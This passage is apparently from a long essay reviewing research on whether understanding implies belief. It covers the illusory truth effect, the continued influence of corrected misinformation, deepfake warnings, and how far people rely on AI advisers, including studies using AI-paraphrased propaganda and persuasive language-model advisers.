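Porot and Mandelbaum concede that people in a sceptical frame of mind seem able to reject information quickly and flexibly. They infer that the rejection system is ready in advance, while a vigilance theorist would say that suspicion can keep the belief from forming. Researchers could test these two readings by distracting a sceptical person, starting before a sentence begins. On Porot and Mandelbaum's account, the person should then believe more falsehoods, because rejection needs attention. If the person believes no more falsehoods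 than without the distraction, then at least some vigilance works without attention, and the case that belief always comes first is much weaker.

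## Repetition and the illusory truth effect

People tend to find a statement truer when they come across it again. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Gilbert's theory is one of several possible explanations, and the effect is much better established than any of them.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated the illusory truth effect in 1977. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes their experiment. People rated plausible statements in three sessions, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). In the second and third sessions, half of the statements were repeated and half were new. People rated the repeated statements as truer each time, and the increase was about the same for true and false ones. The sessions were two weeks apart,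 according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later study of repeated opinions.

Most experiments since then have had two phases. In the exposure phase, people read a list of statements, often while doing a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, they judge the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. Careful researchers rotate the lists so that every statement is old for some people and new for others, which means a difference in the ratings must come from the earlier exposure. They usually pick statements that few people can check from memory, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days".

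### How large the effect is

In the largest review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 366 estimates from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for bias, they put the average effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). On a bell curve, that is a shift from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

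The correction was necessary because the less precise studies had reported larger effects, as would happen if researchers tended not to publish small studies that found nothing. Ye and colleagues used the relation between precision and effect size to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. They also had to fill in many numbers missing from the original papers, but the average stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 across the methods they tried. The effect is therefore almost certainly real, though it varied a great deal between studies.

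Much of the variation depended on what happened when people first read the statements.

| Circumstances | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People just read or heard the statements at first | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task at first | 0.42 |
| People judged the statements' truth at first | 0.10 |
| Nothing indicated whether a statement was true | 0.43 |
| Something indicated that it was true | 0.70 |
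| Something indicated that it was false | −0.18 |
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| A general warning before the first reading | 0.34 |
| No such warning | 0.44 |

When people judged the statements' truth the first time, repetition had little or no effect. When they learned that a particular statement was false, they later rated it as less true than statements they had never seen. But a general warning that some statements might be false made no significant difference. These averages come from studies that also differed in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies one thing at a time. In such an experiment, Jalbert and colleagues found that a warning before the first reading reduced the effect.

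The kind of indication may matter too. Telling people afterwards which statements had been false seemed to work well, as did telling them that a source was unreliable, but labelling a statement false had no reliable effect. Ye and colleagues had only five estimates for labels and seven for feedback given afterwards, and they advise caution.

### Ease, familiarity and coherence

The most common explanation is fluency. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. This is often sensible because, as a reviewer of the meta-analysis points out in its *Peer Review File*, fluency goes along with coherence, agreement among other people and fit with what one already knows. People make a mistake when the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as a readable font, and they still take it as a sign of truth. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a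 formal model to argue that believing repeated statements more makes people's beliefs more accurate overall when their sources are usually truthful.

If fluency is the cause, people should rate statements that are easier to process as truer even without repetition. Hassan and Barber cite studies in which people rated statements as truer when the type was easy to read or the speech easy to understand. The link between ease and truth also seems to be learned. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment in which people came to associate ease with falsehood and the effect of repetition reversed. But Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, note that experiments on visual contrast, which test ease without repetition, have had mixed results.

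Another explanation is that people trust a statement because they recognise it, or at least find it familiar. In the 2025 experiments by Nadarevic and Erdfelder, a statement's rated truth depended more on whether people *thought* they had seen it before than on whether they really had. The difference was larger when they were sure of their memory. This suggests that memory plays a part, although a statement could also seem familiar because it sounds true.

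Unkelbach and Rom proposed the third explanation, that a statement seems truer when its parts are more coherently linked in memory. Reading that lithium is the lightest metal links "lithium" with "lightest" and "metal", and reading it again strengthens the links. Their theory easily explains why a paraphrase works at least as well as an exact repetition, as Ye and colleagues found. It also fits Unkelbach and Rom's own finding that contradictions of what people have read seem less true despite being easier to process.

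The three explanations are hard to separate, partly because stronger links in memory would also make a statement easier to process. Varying the delay between readings doesn't help much. *The Trajectory of Truth* explains that recognition, familiarity and fluency should all fade with time, so all three predict a smaller effect after a longer delay. Right after a repetition, people may also notice why the statement feels easy and discount the feeling.

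A more promising method is to break each judgement into stages. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* used a diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until there is enough for one answer. Repetition shortened reading times and made people lean towards "true". It also seemed to make evidence build up faster, but only when the analysis included reading time. So the effect probably has more than one mechanism.

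### Each repetition adds less

Most experiments repeat a statement no more than three times, while an advertisement or a political slogan may reach the same person dozens of times. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. A week later, 51 people in the first experiment and 57 in the second rated the old statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

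| Earlier exposures | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first exposure raised the average rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 together added 0.61. A logarithmic curve, which rises ever more slowly, fitted the ratings better than a straight line. Hassan and Barber conclude that further repetitions keep raising ratings slightly, but the differences beyond nine exposures were not significant, so ratings may have risen very slowly or not at all after that point.

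The statements were all plausible and true. The sessions were tedious, with more than 400 trials in the second experiment, and Hassan and Barber suggest that boredom may have made people less critical and so increased the effect.

### Knowing better does not fully protect

In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition can make statements seem truer even when they contradict what most people know. Researchers had long assumed that repetition works only on statements people can't check, since otherwise they would use what they know. In the team's second experiment, which *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* describes and reanalyses, people judged 176 statements, half of them about things most people know. Repetition raised the judged truth even of falsehoods such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth".

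Fazio and colleagues compared two multinomial models of how this could happen. In one, people consult their knowledge first and rely on fluency only if they don't know the answer. In the other, fluency sometimes leads people to answer "true" before they consult their knowledge.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose people know the answer 60% of the time, guess "true" half the time when they have nothing to go on, and rely on fluency 20% of the time when they get the chance, but only for repeated statements. They would then answer "true" this often:

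| Statement | New | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| False | 20% | 24% | 36% |

The models differ only in their predictions about false statements. If people consult their knowledge before relying on fluency, repetition makes them slightly more likely to call any statement true, but they still distinguish true statements from false ones as well as before. If they rely on fluency first, repetition makes them worse at telling the two apart, because fluency sometimes overrides what they know.

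Fazio and colleagues' results favoured the fluency-first model. Schmidt and Heck tested both models more severely by telling some people that most of the statements were true and others that most were false, and in two of the three experiments they paid for correct answers. In the last and clearest experiment, with 240 people, the fluency-first model fitted well and the original knowledge-first model did not. But a revised knowledge-first model, which allows people to know more about true statements than about false ones, did well in some earlier analyses, and Schmidt and Heck say researchers can't yet rule it out.

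Another finding is a problem for both models. In the fluency-first model, repetition determined the answer an estimated 8% of the time for people who believed a quarter of the statements were true, and 26% of the time for those who believed three-quarters were. Expectations shouldn't change how easy a sentence is to read, but they might change how much people trust a feeling of ease or familiarity. "Fluency" in these models therefore probably refers to several things.

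### Why absurd claims seem immune

Some early experiments found that repetition had no effect on belief in absurd claims such as "The Earth is a perfect square". In 2019, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook argued that repetition might increase belief in such claims as much as in any others, and that a true-or-false question would usually fail to detect the increase.

To illustrate their argument, suppose people's impressions of how true each statement seems fall on a hidden scale, forming a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. People answer "true" whenever their impression is above a fixed point, and repetition moves every statement up the scale by 0.3.

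| "True" answers when new | "True" answers when repeated | Visible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| 20% | 29% | 9 points |
| 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| 80% | 87% | 7 points |
| 98% | 99% | 1 point |

When a statement is in the middle of the plausibility range, many people are close to the threshold for calling it true, so a small push from repetition changes many answers. The same push changes very few answers for an absurd claim, because almost everyone is far below the threshold. The visible effect is therefore largest in the middle of the range and tiny at both ends, even though repetition shifts people's underlying judgment by the same amount throughout. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook found roughly this pattern for statements ranging from absurd to obvious. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, built a statistical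 model of this idea and reanalysed data from two experiments. They also found that the effect is usually largest for ambiguous statements.

Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, used a finer measure to look for a shift in belief that coarser ones could miss. They showed 232 people absurd statements, such as the claim that elephants run faster than cheetahs, five times each. The participants then rated these and new absurd statements from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). New statements averaged −43.6 and repeated ones −41.2, so repetition made the claims seem slightly less false, but still far from true.

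Only 53% of people rated the repeated statements higher, while 28% rated them lower and 19% showed no difference. Lacassagne and colleagues suggest that some people are less prone to the effect than others. That is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Each person rated eight repeated and eight new statements, so chance alone would lead some people to rate the repeated ones lower. The people who showed no difference had rated nearly everything at the very bottom of the scale, where a small rise could easily go unrecorded.

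### What a second reading can reveal about the first

These experiments don't test whether people accept a statement when they first understand it, because they compare repeated statements with new ones, which people have also understood by the time they rate them. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, new statements received an average rating of 3.64, barely above the middle of the scale. A Cartesian would say that people had understood these statements without being convinced, while a Spinozan would say that people had accepted them and then begun to doubt them before giving a rating. Both views are compatible with the higher ratings for statements people had encountered before.

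A Spinozan can also explain the increase. Someone who reads a statement without judging it would leave it in memory as true, and might draw on that memory when they see the statement again. This would explain why the effect nearly disappears when people judge the statements first, since judging gives them a chance to reject the false ones. But judging might instead reduce the effect by bringing relevant knowledge to mind, or people might later remember their verdict and repeat it. According to Ye and colleagues, the benefit of judging wears off after about two days. This doesn't help to decide whether the Spinozan is right, because people who have forgotten their verdict could be relying on either an old belief or a feeling of ease.

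Other findings fit the Spinozan explanation less well. Some studies found that readers rated a sentence as truer in clear type than in faint type, although they could understand it in both and so should have accepted it in both. Nine exposures to a statement also raised ratings more than one did. If people fully accepted the statement the first time, later exposures should have added little. A Spinozan could reply that belief comes in degrees and each reading strengthens it. That may be right, but then repetition produces most of the belief, and understanding alone may have produced a belief too weak to matter.

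Gilbert's glark experiment was in effect an illusory truth experiment with a very short gap between readings. Dozens of later studies have found similar effects, which makes his result more credible, but any explanation of those studies would also explain his result.

The effect was also small. Five readings moved people's ratings by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. According to the strong claim, a reader who has just understood the statement that elephants outrun cheetahs believes it. The ratings were made too late to capture that moment, so they neither refute the strong claim nor support it.

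### When repetition looks like a sales pitch

Repetition can backfire if people notice it and suspect a motive. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which Koch and Zerback put the sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" one, three, five or seven times into a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme, who had an obvious interest in the claim. Repetition itself made the claim more believable, but it also made readers feel that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their trust in the speaker and their belief in the claim. *Effects of message repetition and negativity on credibility judgments and political attitudes* (2017) also notes that too many repetitions can make a political message less credible.

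However, *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports, from four preregistered experiments, that repetition can also make a statement's source seem more credible. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. People who read one sentence seven times in a short interview are almost certain to notice the repetition and may suspect a motive, whereas they have little reason to suspect one when statements are repeated in a long, unrelated list.

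People might also distrust familiar claims when most of what they read is advertising. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested this with 527 people and made-up brands. Each person read 60 statements about products, which were labeled as advertising, labeled as coming from scientific studies, or given no source. Advertising made up 20% of the statements for one group and 60% for the other.

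People later rated the repeated statements as truer than new ones, by a similar amount in both groups. Whether the label had said "Advertising" or "Study" made no significant difference. In a second experiment, 519 people judged the truth of each statement when they first read it. Bell and colleagues found no illusory truth effect in either group, and people rated the repeated advertising claims as slightly less true than the other repeated claims.

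The failure to adjust is surprising because people do notice such proportions. In earlier work with the same mixture, those who had seen mostly advertising were much more likely to guess that a statement came from an advertisement. They seem not to have used this knowledge when judging truth, perhaps because advertising is biased but not always false, so seeing mostly advertising is only a weak reason for doubt. In another study, which Bell and colleagues cite, people did change how they used fluency after learning that *every* statement in the first phase was false.

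### AI-paraphrased campaign messages

Online propaganda campaigns often post the same text from many accounts, a tactic called CopyPasta. Identical posts are easy for readers and platforms to spot. A language model can reword a message at almost no cost, so that the posts look like the independent opinions of many people. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this tactic AIPasta and test whether it persuades people better than CopyPasta.

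The researchers took copied tweets from two real campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 US presidential election had been stolen and the other that a group of elites was using the COVID-19 pandemic for profit and power. They had ChatGPT reword and restructure the tweets while keeping their meaning. The paraphrases had a 44% more varied vocabulary than the originals, and their meanings were only about 7% less similar to one another.

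In mid-2024, 1,200 US adults saw a page of posts on each topic. For one group, seven of every ten posts were copies of the campaign's message, and for another, the same share were paraphrases of it. A third group saw neither copies nor paraphrases. After each page, people rated how true the campaign's claims were, how likely they were to share a post and how many others agreed with the claims.

Neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief in the claims across the whole sample. For the exact claim people had seen, paraphrases raised belief by 0.13 on a six-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.29. Paraphrases did raise people's estimates of how many others agreed with the campaign's broad claim, by 1.7 points compared with the control group. Copied posts raised these estimates by 1.2 points, but this was not significant. The difference between paraphrases and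 copies was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that paraphrasing works better than copying.

Paraphrases increased Republicans' belief in the exact claim by 0.30 more than Democrats', and also had a larger effect on how much agreement they perceived. Perceived agreement also rose more among people who knew less about the campaigns. Dash and colleagues had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the result for belief was only just significant (p = .046).

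The party difference doesn't necessarily mean that Republicans are more easily influenced by repetition. Without seeing any campaign posts, Republicans rated the exact claims at 3.9 out of 6 on average and Democrats at 2.0. The same underlying change in belief may have been easier to see in Republicans' ratings because they were near the middle of the scale.

The design may also have hidden part of the effect. In a standard experiment, people judge old and new statements together, so the old ones stand out as easier to process. Here, people judged one campaign's claims at a time, and comparing separate groups can shrink or remove the effect. The repetitions came all at once, and Dash and colleagues cite evidence that spacing them out increases belief more.

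People who had seen copied posts were less willing to share one than people in the control group, while those who had seen paraphrases were not significantly less willing. Software for detecting AI-written text also did little better than chance at telling the paraphrases from the originals. So paraphrasing, at least with the 2023 model that Dash and colleagues used, may help a campaign mainly by disguising it. They also cite research suggesting that a falsehood is harder to correct after people have seen it in several wordings.

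## Corrections and the continued influence effect

A false statement can keep influencing people's reasoning after someone has corrected it, even when they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Gilbert's model could explain it if people believed the statement as soon as they understood it and never managed to reject it fully. But the usual experiments give people good reason to believe the statement at first, so they show that information is hard to undo once accepted, without showing that understanding alone made people accept it.

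### The warehouse fire

In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) had 64 students read a booklet of reports about a warehouse fire, adapted from a story that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow had used in 1988. (A fuller and better-known article followed in 1994.) The booklet contained 13 short messages, one to a page, and students could not turn back. For two of the three groups, the fifth message said that a storage closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. A later message from a police investigator said that the closet had been empty. One group read this correction on the next page, and the other read it as the twelfth message. The fifth message for the third group, the control, said that the closet was empty.

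The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered a questionnaire. Ten questions covered facts in the reports. Ten more required students to infer, for example, what might have caused the toxic fumes or why an insurer might refuse to pay. These questions didn't mention the paint, so a student who blamed the fumes on burning paint was using information that the investigator had withdrawn. The last two questions checked whether students had noticed a correction.

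Both corrected groups referred to the paint and cylinders more often than the control group did. If the three groups were about the same size, the difference was roughly one standard deviation, which is large. The corrected groups also gave more answers that blamed carelessness.

The timing of the correction made no difference. Researchers had suspected that people draw conclusions from a false statement before it is corrected and then fail to find and revise them all. But students who read the correction on the page right after the false statement had little time to draw conclusions, and they made as many inferences from the paint as students who read it later. They must have made those inferences after reading that the paint wasn't there.

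We can't tell from this whether understanding the fifth message was enough to make students believe it. The message was an official report that the closet held paint, and nothing before the correction contradicted it. A Cartesian reader would have considered the report, found it credible and accepted it, so both models predict that students already believed it when the correction came. The crime reports that marked false statements in a different colour were a better test of this, because readers knew from the start which statements to ignore.

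### How much influence remains

Researchers have pooled studies of corrections to estimate how much a correction helps, compared with leaving the falsehood uncorrected, and how much the falsehood still influences people after a correction, compared with people who never encountered it. These two questions are easy to confuse.

Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined the results of 65 studies and found that corrections moderately reduced belief in misinformation. The average correlation was .35, equivalent to a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Corrections worked much better on misinformation that researchers had made up for an experiment (.48) than on real-world misinformation (.14).

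*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. Corrections did not entirely remove the influence of misinformation, but the average remaining effect was small and barely significant (p = .045). It was a correlation of .05 in size, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is far less than in the warehouse experiment. Results varied a good deal, though, and corrections worked less well when the falsehood had come from a credible source, when people had met it several times, or when the correction came late.

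A newer meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín (2023) had less encouraging results. Across 75 studies of science misinformation, corrections changed beliefs by an average of only 0.11 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute this null result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Chan and Albarracín (2025) explain in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that they had combined several kinds of study, including ones on debunking, belief updating and continued influence. Simmons (2025) objects to all such averages in *Meaningless Means #4*, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. His objection applies to the more encouraging averages too. It seems safe to say that corrections usually help and that misinformation often keeps some influence afterwards,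 but not to put a single number on either effect.

### Why corrections fall short

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | Influence should be strongest when | Influence should shrink when |
|---|---|---|
| The correction leaves a gap in the story | The falsehood explained what happened | The correction supplies another cause |
| People fail to retrieve the correction | Time has passed, or people were distracted when they read it | Something brings the correction to mind |
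| People distrust the corrector | The correction comes from a doubtful source | The corrector is credible |

On the first explanation, people build a mental model of an event as they read about it. Paint and gas cylinders explain why the warehouse fire was so fierce and the smoke so toxic. If a correction removes them, the fire has no cause, and people may prefer a complete but wrong story to a correct one with a gap. Walter and Tukachinsky's finding that coherent corrections work better supports this. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) add further support in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, noting that corrections often completely undo the effect of false descriptions of someone's behaviour on how others see that person. They suggest this is because those studies used several loosely connected descriptions, whereas an account of a single incident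 is incomplete without a culprit.

According to the retrieval explanation, people store both the falsehood and its correction, but a question may remind them only of the falsehood. A question about toxic fumes, for example, is more likely to remind them of the paint than of the message that the closet was empty. This would explain how someone can ignore the correction when answering a question, then describe it accurately a minute later when asked about it.

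The third explanation is that some people don't believe the correction. In work by Guillory and Geraci, a main reason people disbelieved a correction was that they distrusted its source. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from whoever had spread the falsehood, perhaps because people rarely say they were wrong when they weren't.

All three explanations could be true at once, and none requires the Spinozan model. A reader who believed the report about the paint only after assessing it would still have the same gap, trouble with memory and doubts about the investigator.

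### When it is reasonable to keep some of the belief

Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020) argue in *The rational continued influence of misinformation* that continued influence can be rational, because a retraction is also a claim that people may have reason to doubt. Most researchers have treated continued influence as a mistake.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the closet held paint, and an investigator then reports that it did. If investigators report paint in 90% of the cases where it is present and 10% of the cases where it is not, the chance rises to 69%. The investigator then retracts the report. If investigators retract 90% of their false reports and 10% of their true ones, the chance falls back to 20%. But if they retract 70% of their false reports and 30% of their true ones, perhaps because owners put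 pressure on them, the chance falls only to 49%, and the reader can believe in the paint more than at the start without having made an error.

So a retraction returns belief to its starting point only if it is as strong as the evidence it withdraws. Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, add that the original report and the retraction are seldom independent, since whoever issues the retraction usually knows about the original. They asked 101 people how reliable they thought the sources in four news stories were, and how likely each source was to make a mistaken report. They entered the answers into a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how much each belief should change given new evidence. In this model, a contradiction should mainly lower trust in the sources and leave belief in the original claim above its starting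 point.

People did lower their trust in sources that contradicted themselves or each other. But their stated belief in the original claim fell further than it should have according to the model, and in the 2020 article, very few people carried out the full calculation. The argument therefore shows that some continued influence would be sensible, but not that people arrive at it in a sensible way. It also doesn't apply to people who fully accept a correction but still use the falsehood.

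### Can a correction make things worse?

A correction usually has to repeat the falsehood, and repetition makes statements seem truer, so some researchers feared that corrections could backfire. The main evidence was an unpublished study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz. Half an hour after reading a flyer of "myths vs. facts" about the flu vaccine, many people remembered myths as facts, and they liked the vaccine less than people who hadn't seen the flyer. Because of such findings, guides for teachers and journalists advised against repeating a myth to correct it. But Cameron and colleagues later compared several formats, including the same flyer, and found that the "myths vs. facts" format reduced misconceptions the most and a facts-only version did worst.

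Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, looked for the effect where it seemed most likely, among people who first meet a falsehood in its correction. They chose 12 claims that hardly anyone had heard, half of them false, and presented them as social media posts. Some people saw only fact-checks, which repeated the claim with a green tick and "TRUE" or a red cross and "FALSE". A week later, they rated their agreement with statements that would follow if the claims were true. Others rated the same statements without having seen any claims or fact-checks. In the third experiment, people also had to remember a pattern of dots while reading each fact-check, which was very simple for half of them and complex for the rest.

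The table gives the average agreement with inferences from the false claims, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Experiment | Never saw the claims | Saw only the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| First (371 people) | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| Second (939 people) | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| Third (408 people), easy pattern | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| Third, hard pattern | 5.11 | 5.08 |

The first experiment found a small backfire (p = .022). The second, larger experiment found none. In the third, corrections with the easy pattern made people reason less in line with the false claims. Together, the results on this measure were about nine times as likely if corrections have no effect after a week as if they have one. People's direct ratings of the false claims showed no backfire in any experiment.

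The effect of the corrections did wear off. In the second experiment, people tested straight away scored 3.65, well below the 5.01 of people who had seen nothing, but this benefit was gone within a week. Belief in the true claims that the fact-checks had confirmed showed no such decline. Ecker and colleagues think this is because familiarity and memory of the label both increase belief in a true claim, whereas memory of the label has to counteract familiarity when a claim is false.

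The hard pattern, a form of cognitive load, cancelled the benefit of "FALSE" labels on people's inferences and did not significantly weaken "TRUE" labels, an asymmetry similar to Gilbert's. But the Spinozan model seems to predict a worse outcome, since people whom load keeps from rejecting a claim should later reason like people who read it with no label. In the second experiment, people who read the claims without labels scored 5.51 after a week, while readers with the hard pattern scored 5.08, about the same as people who had never seen the claims. Perhaps the dots were too light a load, since readers could take as long as they liked over each post. Even so, the result suggests that people can read a new falsehood while distracted and, a week later, be no more misled than if they had never read it.

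Ecker and colleagues conclude that it is safe to repeat a falsehood once to correct it. This may even help by making clear which belief needs to change. They advise against repeating it more than necessary, however, and warn that the wording of a correction can do harm in other ways. For example, an official who denies any plans for a carbon tax may convince people that no tax is coming but still leave them thinking of climate policy as a matter of taxes.

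### Warnings that come first

Warning people before they read a false statement is a stronger test of the Spinozan model than correcting them afterward. People who already know that a statement is false have no good reason to accept it, so if it still influences them, the cause can't be a belief that was reasonable when they formed it.

Many warnings are too vague for this purpose. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), told people at the outset that they might be misled. A detailed explanation of the continued influence effect reduced but did not eliminate people's reliance on the falsehood. These people knew that something might be wrong but not what, so they could still reasonably believe each statement until it was corrected. Walter and Murphy found that forewarnings had less effect on average (.16)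 than rebuttals (.38), which may be partly because people learn from a rebuttal exactly what is false.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) used more specific warnings in three preregistered experiments. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video of someone saying or doing something they never said or did. In the first two experiments, people watched a fictional local official apparently admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed that someone had seen her eating a burger. Before the video, some viewers read that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group in the first two experiments saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

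Viewers rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

| Experiment | Confession inaudible | Fake video, specific warning | Warned viewers who thought it was fake | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | −0.40 | 0.87 | 0.87 | – |
| Second (275 people) | −0.29 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 2.14 |
| Third (223 people) | – | 1.04 | 0.67 | 2.00 (real video) |

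In the second experiment, the warning lowered the average rating of the fake video considerably, by about a point and a half. But warned viewers still leaned towards thinking Carter guilty, and so did those who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 viewers gave its content as a reason for thinking him guilty.

The strong claim is only one of several possible explanations for this result. The viewers who "thought it was fake" appear to include those who answered only "maybe yes". Someone who thinks a video may be fake also thinks it may be real, and can sensibly give the confession some weight. In the second experiment, the "fake" group also included viewers who had read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. Many viewers gave flaws in the picture, rather than the warning, as the reason for their answer, so they may not have trusted the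 warning much.

The attention check may also have inflated the effect. The first two experiments excluded viewers who heard the confession but couldn't say where Carter claimed the money was hidden. Anyone who took the warning seriously and stopped listening would have failed this check, so the analysis would have left out the people on whom the warning worked best.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a further problem, which is that Carter is fictional. Viewers had to judge him on the basis of a video that was fake within the fiction. Some may have taken the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge, much as a filmgoer will call a character guilty. The viewers' written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule it out.

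Spearing and colleagues ran two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people. Everyone read an account of a hit-and-run crash that included a local politician's complaint about the state of the road. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named the politician as the driver, and some of them first read a warning that the video was a deepfake and its content "likely to be false". The warning reduced how guilty the politician seemed, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video did.

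In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with convictions for fraud. Attacking her character made viewers less inclined to blame the politician, but it did not make the warning work better. Together, the warning and the attack removed only about half of the video's effect. The reports named no other suspect, so the remaining influence fits the idea that people need someone to fill the gap in a story. Viewers might also wonder why anyone would fake an accusation against an innocent man. The warning's phrase "likely to be false" also leaves some room for belief, as it would in real life.

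A fake can also do harm when few people believe it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Over a week in 2021, participants saw either a real political speech or a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate politician Sybrand Buma attacked immigrants. Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches but still thought less of the politicians after watching them, especially politicians they had supported. Fact-checks straight after the video reduced belief in it further but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Advice beforehand on how to spot fabricated news had almost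 no effect. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

American viewers who saw the fake video twice thought even less of Pelosi, but did not find it any more believable. This is hard to explain if their opinion of her fell because they believed what she seemed to say. An unpleasant video may leave people with a worse feeling about whoever appears in it. A Spinozan could say that viewers believed the speech unconsciously, but their lower opinion of Pelosi is poor evidence of that, because the feeling alone could explain it.

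A better test would ask about something that follows only if the content is true. After the bribery video, for example, researchers could ask where the police should search for the money, and compare the answers with those of people who had heard the same hiding place mentioned in an openly invented story. They would also need to give viewers a warning they had every reason to trust and a second suspect who could explain the crime. If the fake confession still influenced where people said to search, that would be much stronger evidence that they had accepted what they knew to be false.

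## Whether people accept AI assertions by default

People who ask a chatbot a question rarely get a warning that a particular answer is false. They read the answer and either rely on it, meaning they adopt it in their own decision, or don't. Reliance is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Someone may rely on an answer because they accepted it as soon as they understood it, because they trust AI systems in general, or because the chatbot gave convincing reasons.

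### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) partly separated these explanations. In four experiments, they varied how often an AI adviser was right, whether people found out, and whether the adviser gave reasons. They used 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, on which intuition often fails. For one question, people had to say when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size (day 9, not day 5). In a trial run, people got 47% of the questions right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

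Participants first answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them by text message with an "advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it to argue as persuasively as it could for the answer they assigned. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

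In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who switched gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Some participants in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

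| Experiment | Did people learn the correct answers along the way? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third (420 students), conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Third, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Third, one-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

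With feedback, people relied much more on an adviser that had been right. Without feedback, an adviser's record made no significant difference, and in the third experiment people relied slightly more on the one that had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimated from participants' confidence that about 40% would have changed their answers anyway in the first experiment, but only about 3% in the third. The 61% in the table is therefore less striking than it looks, and the 48% is more striking.

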